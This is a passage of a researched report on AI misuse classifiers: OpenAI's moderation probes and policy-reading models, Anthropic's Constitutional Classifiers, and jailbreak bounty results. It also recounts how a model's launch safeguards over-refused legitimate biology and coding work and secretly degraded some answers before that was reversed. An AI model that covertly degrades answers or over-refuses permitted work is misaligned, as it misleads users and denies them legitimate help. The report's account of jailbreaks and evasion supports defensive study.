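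After each alarm, the researchers labelled 300 new items and retrained only the probes. They counted the system as repaired if its recall and its rate of blocking harmless items were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the change. They allowed up to four attempts, each with another 300 labels. This repaired the system in 79 of 100 episodes, and the other 21 would have required retraining the classifier itself. In a second test, they kept adding labels until they ran out of suitable examples.

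| New content (10 episodes each) | Not repaired with up to 1,200 labels | Not repaired with all available labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 4 | 3 |
| Sensitive information | 4 | 0 |
| Stereotypes | 3 | 1 |
| Toxic language | 3 | 3 |
| Mental health | 2 | 3 |
| Violence | 2 | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 0 |
| Defamation | 1 | 0 |
| Material harm | 1 | 0 |
| Fraud | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 13 |

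More labels solved the problem for sensitive information but not for most of the disinformation cases. Two rows get worse because the two tests drew different samples and some episodes were close to the limit. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 successfully repaired episodes and stayed the same or fell in the other 35.

Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier in only one failed episode, which involved disinformation. Recall rose by about 6 points, but in four of five training runs the retrained classifier blocked too many harmless items. Adding retrained probes fixed this. On a larger test set, however, the original classifier with new probes also met the standard, so retraining the classifier may not have been necessary.

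The method requires access to the classifier's internal states, which a developer using someone else's moderation service doesn't have. Nobody has yet tested it on changes that occurred naturally in a live product.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns a policy only from examples that people have labelled according to it, so changing a rule means relabelling data and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, takes the policy as an input along with the content to check, so a developer can change a rule by editing the policy text. Each model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict.

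OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the company uses an internal tool similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, called Safety Reasoner, when it launches products. The company often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Adjusting the policies can reduce false positives within the time retraining would take. Developers can also share policies as text, and in March 2026 OpenAI published a set for protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

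This flexibility requires a lot of computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs while the user is already receiving the answer, which avoids a delay but means that the user may see part of a harmful answer before the system intervenes.

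Accuracy is also a problem. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies at once and had to get every verdict right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of the items and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the larger gpt-oss model without the extra training. These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy, because a single wrong verdict fails the whole item. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

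On the 2022 moderation test set, both sizes reached an F1 score of 0.83, slightly above GPT-5's 0.80. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, though it did not include one in these comparisons. A team could therefore use a policy-reading model to cover a new kind of misuse immediately and train a conventional classifier once it has enough labeled examples.

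### Revising the policy, data and classifier together

Sometimes a classifier's mistakes reveal a gap in the policy. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes to revise an image classifier, its policy and its training data together. After each round of training, GPT-4o examined the images the classifier had misclassified. If they showed a category of content the policy did not cover, GPT-4o added that category to the policy.

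Four models, including the classifier, then voted on whether each training image fitted its category under the new policy. The researchers removed images with too little support and retrained the classifier. They repeated this until the dataset stopped shrinking or the classifier stopped improving. The classifier's vote counted for more in later rounds, when its outputs should have been more reliable. The finished classifier correctly classified 92.0% of the images on one test and 91.3% on another, well above GPT-4o on both.

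Leaving this work to models saves people a lot of reviewing, but it has risks. A classifier that votes on its own training data may remove the examples that would have corrected it. And deciding what a product should forbid depends partly on values, so a company would have good reason to have people approve the changes GPT-4o proposes.

### Privacy limits on learning from users

All these methods work best with real conversations, which may contain medical details, business secrets or confessions. OpenAI masked personal information in its 2022 training data and withheld its production test set for privacy and legal reasons. Outsiders could therefore test the classifier only on public text, where its performance matters less than on live traffic.

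Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that developers send through its API unless they opt in. It does not keep text sent to the Moderation API, so by default it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes in other companies' products. For most other API services, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, though approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI does train on ChatGPT conversations when users allow it, partly to improve safety, according to its article *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The resulting data may underrepresent business customers and people who care most about privacy.

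Misuse spread over many conversations is hard to detect if the company keeps none of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated checks look for patterns in content that stays on the customer's servers, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with a key only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected violation but can't read the conversation. That may be enough to suspend an account, but OpenAI has no text to label and so can't use the case to retrain a classifier unless the customer agrees to share the conversation.

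## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from prototype to production

OpenAI's moderation classifier improved mostly because people labelled real traffic. That approach works poorly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since very few users ask for help with them and a single missed case could be far more serious. Anthropic instead trained its classifiers to detect content about these weapons using examples that language models wrote from a list of rules. It then rebuilt the system several times between January 2025 and January 2026.

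The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to make a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would help much less than a universal one.

### Turning written rules into training data

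Anthropic calls its list of rules a constitution. The example constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers chemical weapons. It forbids topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows school chemistry, household products and cooking. It also allows some requests that are harmful in other ways, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifier learns to recognise chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general.

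A language model without safety training writes questions about every topic on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds harmless requests collected from contractors and trains the classifier, which is also a language model, on the whole set.

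Unlike OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, these classifiers need retraining after a change to the rules, but Anthropic can generate the new examples automatically.

Including training examples about allowed topics improved the classifier's robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because it learned the boundary between allowed and disallowed content more precisely. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining.

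### The prototype and the first practical version

The early system used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the chatbot's reply after every token, so the system could stop a reply partway through. In a test with 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 too late, after they had revealed harmful information.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the classifiers, and 183 took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

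For the first practical version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of allowed topics, used more training data, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In a test on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, this increase was not statistically significant.

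The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates how much the method improved, because the practical version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype covered a wider range. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The false positives were also much more common in chemistry than elsewhere.

| Harmless content | Blocked by the classifiers |
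|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Users' chemistry conversations in WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at PhD level | 26% |

(The first and third rows exclude refusals the chatbot made without the classifier.) Most users would hardly notice such a classifier, but a research chemist might be wrongly refused every day. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same robustness, so the mistakes were partly due to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

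Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded with all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

In some respects, the test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live product it could have retrained them on the attacks it saw.

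### Use for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include the classifiers. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the safeguards as a precaution. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

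The constitution now had a middle category for uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to weapons. Organisations that needed such help could apply for an exemption, and Anthropic checked their legitimacy, security and record of following its policies.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the safeguards added around the classifiers. Slower, more accurate classifiers searched stored conversations for jailbreaks. Outside firms monitored forums and black markets for jailbreak methods, and a bounty programme paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The four people who had beaten the public test had taken 50 hours on average, a pace at which the top reward would come to about $520 an hour.

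Before the launch, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on attacks that had worked against an unprotected model. The prototype had blocked 93.1% of them and the new version blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because all the attacks were old. Anthropic also warned that the launched classifiers were smaller than those in the public test and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be less robust.

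The new classifiers also blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, the test O'Brien and colleagues used to measure the effect of filtering training data. It is unclear whether a higher figure would be better, because those questions stand in for dangerous ones and are not meant to be dangerous themselves.

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to resist every attack, so it also measured how fast it could repair them. Using the method of Peng and colleagues, it retrained a classifier on imitations of earlier attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%.

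The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and an hour or two to test, but could take days to release. A weakness in the design could take weeks or months to fix.

Anthropic expected that an effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. That may be tolerable if developing a weapon takes months of questions, because the attacker would keep losing access. Anthropic acknowledged that this offers less protection against someone who needs only a few answers.

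### Reading the reply together with the request

Later testing, some of it by government institutes in the United States and Britain, showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the classifier that judged inputs and the one that judged outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one of the institutes' findings led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness. The government testers had unusual advantages, including access to the classifiers' scores and to unprotected versions of the models.

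In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt and then each new part of the reply together with everything before it. A reply may look innocent until it is read alongside the request that produced it. The change required no new kind of training, since the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

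The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, mainly because a larger model now had to read the replies.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of a large one, an arrangement called a cascade. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

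The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If *c* is the cost of running the large classifier on one exchange, the average cost of the cascade is:

*c*/3 + 0.10 × *c* ≈ 0.43*c*

The cascade therefore uses less than half as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77%. Escalating fewer exchanges could save at most the other 23%, so to reduce compute much further, Anthropic had to find a more efficient way to do the first check.

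In practice, the new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and faster software, which made the large classifier about three times cheaper even without the cascade. Combined with the calculation above, that would imply a nearly sevenfold saving, so the simple formula probably leaves out some costs.

### A probe on the model's internal activations

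As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it has learned and adds up the results. Because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no work. For token *t*, it calculates:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations from all the layers, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The second line turns the score *z*ₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

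A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. Without smoothing, the probe would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. Averaging the 16 scores gives about −1.4, or a 20% probability. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is still 3, so the probe stays sensitive to harm that continues over many tokens.

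In live use, the system calculates a slightly different average:

*z̄*ₜ = *α* *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *z̄*ₜ₋₁

The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old tokens lose influence. This version stores only one number between tokens, whereas the average of 16 requires a list of recent scores.

Training was also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it while the reply is still unfinished. Many harmful exchanges begin like harmless ones, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on these shared beginnings. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight proportional to e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*), where *τ* controls how strongly training concentrates on high scores.

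Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so the probe isn't penalized for treating a harmless beginning as harmless. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single flag can end the reply.

The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

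When both refused 0.1% of WildChat, the probe caught nearly as many recorded attacks as the large classifier, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the large classifier with the small one.

In the final system, the probe checks everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. The system then decides using both scores:

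*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Since the probe requires almost no computation, the average computation is about 0.055*c*, roughly an eighth of the 0.43*c* for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first practical version.

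### What the shadow run measured

The final system had a flag rate of 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% from January 2025, but the versions in between had already improved on that figure.

| Version | Relative cost of computing | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
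| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last step greatly reduced the compute the system needed, but it did not reduce refusals. The resulting version's flag rate was about 40% higher than the earlier cascade's. The two versions ran on different models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain some of the gap.

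Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused, including any real attempts to get help with weapons. At most 0.05% of traffic was therefore wrongly flagged. The average also doesn't show how often the system flagged queries from chemists and biologists, who had the most trouble with the first practical version.

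### How much the red-teaming results prove

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Since some versions received many more attacks than others, Cunningham and colleagues compare vulnerabilities per query.

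Such small counts depend heavily on luck. If testers would find *λ* vulnerabilities on average in a campaign of a given size, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that they find exactly *k*:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

A 95% interval contains the values of *λ* that are reasonably compatible with the count. Testers found one vulnerability in the final system, so the upper limit is the value of *λ* at which they would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ*) = 0.025 gives 5.57. The lower limit is 0.025, the value at which they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the 198,000 queries gives the interval in the last row.

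| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe and large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The final system has the lowest measured rate, but all the intervals overlap. At the oldest version's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The results therefore don't establish that the final system is more robust than the oldest one, and they provide almost no evidence on whether it is more robust than the two in between.

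Combining the three newer versions, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives somewhat better evidence. If all four versions were equally robust, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. Reading the whole exchange probably helped, since all three newer versions do so.

The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals. The Poisson calculation treats queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also raised the programme's top reward to $35,000, replaced half of the questions, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes may have made the attacks more effective. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against testers' credits, which may have encouraged careless attempts and lowered the rate per query.

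A low rate among bounty hunters also doesn't show what more capable attackers can do. A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort, though no bounty hunter had found one that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but the paper doesn't report whether outside experts made a similar attempt on it.

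### Probes at other companies

Google has also put probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores over a long document can hide a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score worked better. Cunningham and colleagues had cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens in their probe experiments, so they could have missed this weakness in longer conversations.

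Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

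Both companies used a language model for difficult cases because probes had been less accurate, but newer probes may need less of this help. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, trained for Reflection AI's model Beam, that carries information forward from earlier tokens. The researchers labelled separate parts of each conversation so the probe could learn to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that followed.

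When the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful parts. A language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The probe may have had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels.

The researchers also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made against Beam, and estimated that the probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted their attacks to Beam without the probe, so the replay doesn't show how they would have responded to it.

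## Claude Fable 5: adjusting classifiers in the months after launch

The classifiers that Anthropic ran in December 2025 covered a narrow range of weapons questions and flagged 0.05% of traffic. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, which it said triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one session can contain many requests, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately made the new safeguards too strict. It wanted to release the model quickly and reduce false positives afterwards.

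### Why the launch settings were so strict

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. At first, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to such partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

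For general release, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs to train a competing model. The cybersecurity safeguard pairs a probe with a larger classifier, like the system Cunningham and colleagues described. Anthropic trained it mostly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it expected widespread abuse to take that form.

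In biology, Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a small set of questions related to weapons. The company no longer thought this was enough, partly because the model could now do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than specialised protein models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes another test, in which three plant disease specialists and three generalist biologists each worked with an expert in language models to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the generalists produced better plans than all three specialists. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise.

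Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, which improved monitoring but somewhat reduced customers' privacy. It said it would use the data only for safety, such as detecting attacks spread over many requests and finding false positives, and not to train new Claude models.

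### Falling back instead of refusing

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and told the user. A developer can tolerate more false positives with this kind of fallback than with refusals, because users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer, though it may be worse.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a flagged request switches a conversation to the fallback model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Even then, it may fall back again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation,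 and they can edit the request.

Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Otherwise they receive a refusal that names the policy area. Fallbacks caused problems for people evaluating Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

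A fallback also doesn't fully block a harmful request, since the less capable model may still help. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several models to complete short tasks related to cyberattacks. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which had its own, weaker safeguards. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already did.

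### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Another safeguard covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the computing systems that train them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards.

With this safeguard, Fable 5 still answered the request, but Anthropic made the answer less useful without telling the user. The original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed methods such as modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal states. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

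Researchers objected within hours, Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else, which would increase its power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the limits would also hold back people who use AI to study diseases such as cancer.

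Lambert mainly objected to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but said Anthropic was entitled to use them. But Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction.

Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". On June 11, two days after the launch, it revised the system card to say that these requests would also fall back to an Opus model. It said users would see every switch and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal.

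Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. If people can see which requests a classifier flags, they can reword a request until it is no longer flagged. To catch reworded requests, the developer has to lower the threshold for flagging, which also catches more harmless requests. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, and it warned that false positives might rise once the safeguard became visible.

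This is a real advantage of hidden safeguards, but Anthropic had accepted the drawback of visible ones in cybersecurity and biology, where it also expected determined attackers. Hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the safeguard limited the model or the model was simply wrong, and so can't report a false positive. Outsiders would have had little chance of checking Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives.

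Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. The company kept it, and it still applies to Fable 5.2, released in November. It covers a narrow set of tasks, including the design of AI chips.

### Suspension and a stricter coding classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

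The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

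Anthropic argued that the method had only got requests through from what it calls the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked in case some are dangerous. The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may still be far from anything harmful. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

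The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. If Anthropic's assessment of the Amazon report is right, programmers were interrupted more often so that the company could block something weaker models would do anyway. The 99% figure applies to a single known technique, and Peng and colleagues had found that a retrained classifier did somewhat worse on variants of an attack than on the attack itself.

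Part of the difficulty was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
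- How easily can others find it?

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. The scale would help the company decide which jailbreaks need an immediate fix, even if that fix blocks additional harmless requests, and which can wait for a more precise classifier. Anthropic also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

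### The biology update

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in early August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

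In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now give users more help with understanding lab results, symptoms and school biology, and help healthcare workers with more clinical tasks.

Total fallbacks fell by less, because the update didn't change the other classifiers. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce a product's total by 42.5% if biology had caused half of them, but by only 8.5% if it had caused a tenth. A coding tool would therefore probably benefit much less than a general chatbot, where people often ask about their health.

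A classifier can produce fewer fallbacks because it has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or because its developer has decided to block less. Anthropic did both. It said the classifier now recognised subtler differences, and it also moved the boundary so that more of the safety margin was allowed. To tell how much protection this cost, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests the classifier caught before and after the update. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. (Dual-use work can serve both good and harmful purposes.)

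Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Better rules can't easily fix this, because the same work may be helpful or dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier that reads only the request may have no information about who sent it or why.

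### Giving professionals a different version

Anthropic responded by verifying users instead of relying only on their requests. At launch, it planned to give a small number of life science researchers a version that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but removed the biology and chemistry ones. By August, its Life Sciences Verification Program let professionals use Mythos and other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program offered similar access to Opus models for security work.

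These programmes let Anthropic keep a strict classifier for the public while still giving some scientists access to the model. They rely on an application process instead of the classifier to establish that a request is legitimate, and students or independent researchers may find that process harder to complete than employees of a large laboratory do. They also create accounts that are more valuable to steal.

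Anthropic released the next model, Fable 5.1, on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

However, it now let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which had been the main activity in the Amazon report less than three months earlier. Writing code to exploit vulnerabilities remained restricted. Customers on the Enterprise plan could also use Claude Security, which runs on the less restricted Mythos 5.1 but only scans code and suggests repairs for people to review. Limiting a product's functions in this way can make a capable model available without removing safeguards from a general chatbot.

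Fable 5.2, released on November 9, kept strong safeguards in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had recently expanded both verification programmes, through which organisations could apply for Mythos. On its help page, Anthropic still advised against using Fable models for professional biology research and told people doing routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

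### Charging for blocked requests

When Fable 5 was new, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output, or count them towards a customer's rate limit. An attacker could therefore test thousands of rewordings against the classifiers for free.

In September, Anthropic began charging for some of these requests and counting all of them towards rate limits. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the current rules.

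| Reason for the block | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories where it measures few false positives. The list is therefore also a rough public indication of which classifiers Anthropic trusts most. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free, presumably because too many of them are harmless.

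At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens would cost 2 cents, and 100,000 of them would cost $2,000. That might discourage an amateur but would hardly deter a government weapons programme. The rate limit may matter more, since it slows an attacker who can afford the charges.

Blocks can also cost legitimate users money. If a biology request falls back to another model, Anthropic charges for both the blocked attempt and the answer, but credits part of the extra cost. After one fallback, the API can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so users don't pay for a block on every message.

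How unfair this is depends on what counts as a false positive. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines it as a use that the classifier isn't meant to block. By that definition, a vaccine researcher's request about virology is correctly blocked, even if its purpose is good, because Anthropic means to block virology. So the biology classifier could have very few false positives even if many scientists were charged for harmless work. In its August announcement, Anthropic had instead used the term for harmless requests within the safety margin, which it blocked on purpose.

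The rule on internal reasoning can also surprise developers. Many ask a model to write out its thinking before it answers, which is now a common cause of refusals. At launch, Anthropic sent requests flagged as distillation to Opus 4.8. It now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and offers no fallback. It advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

### How much misuse gets through

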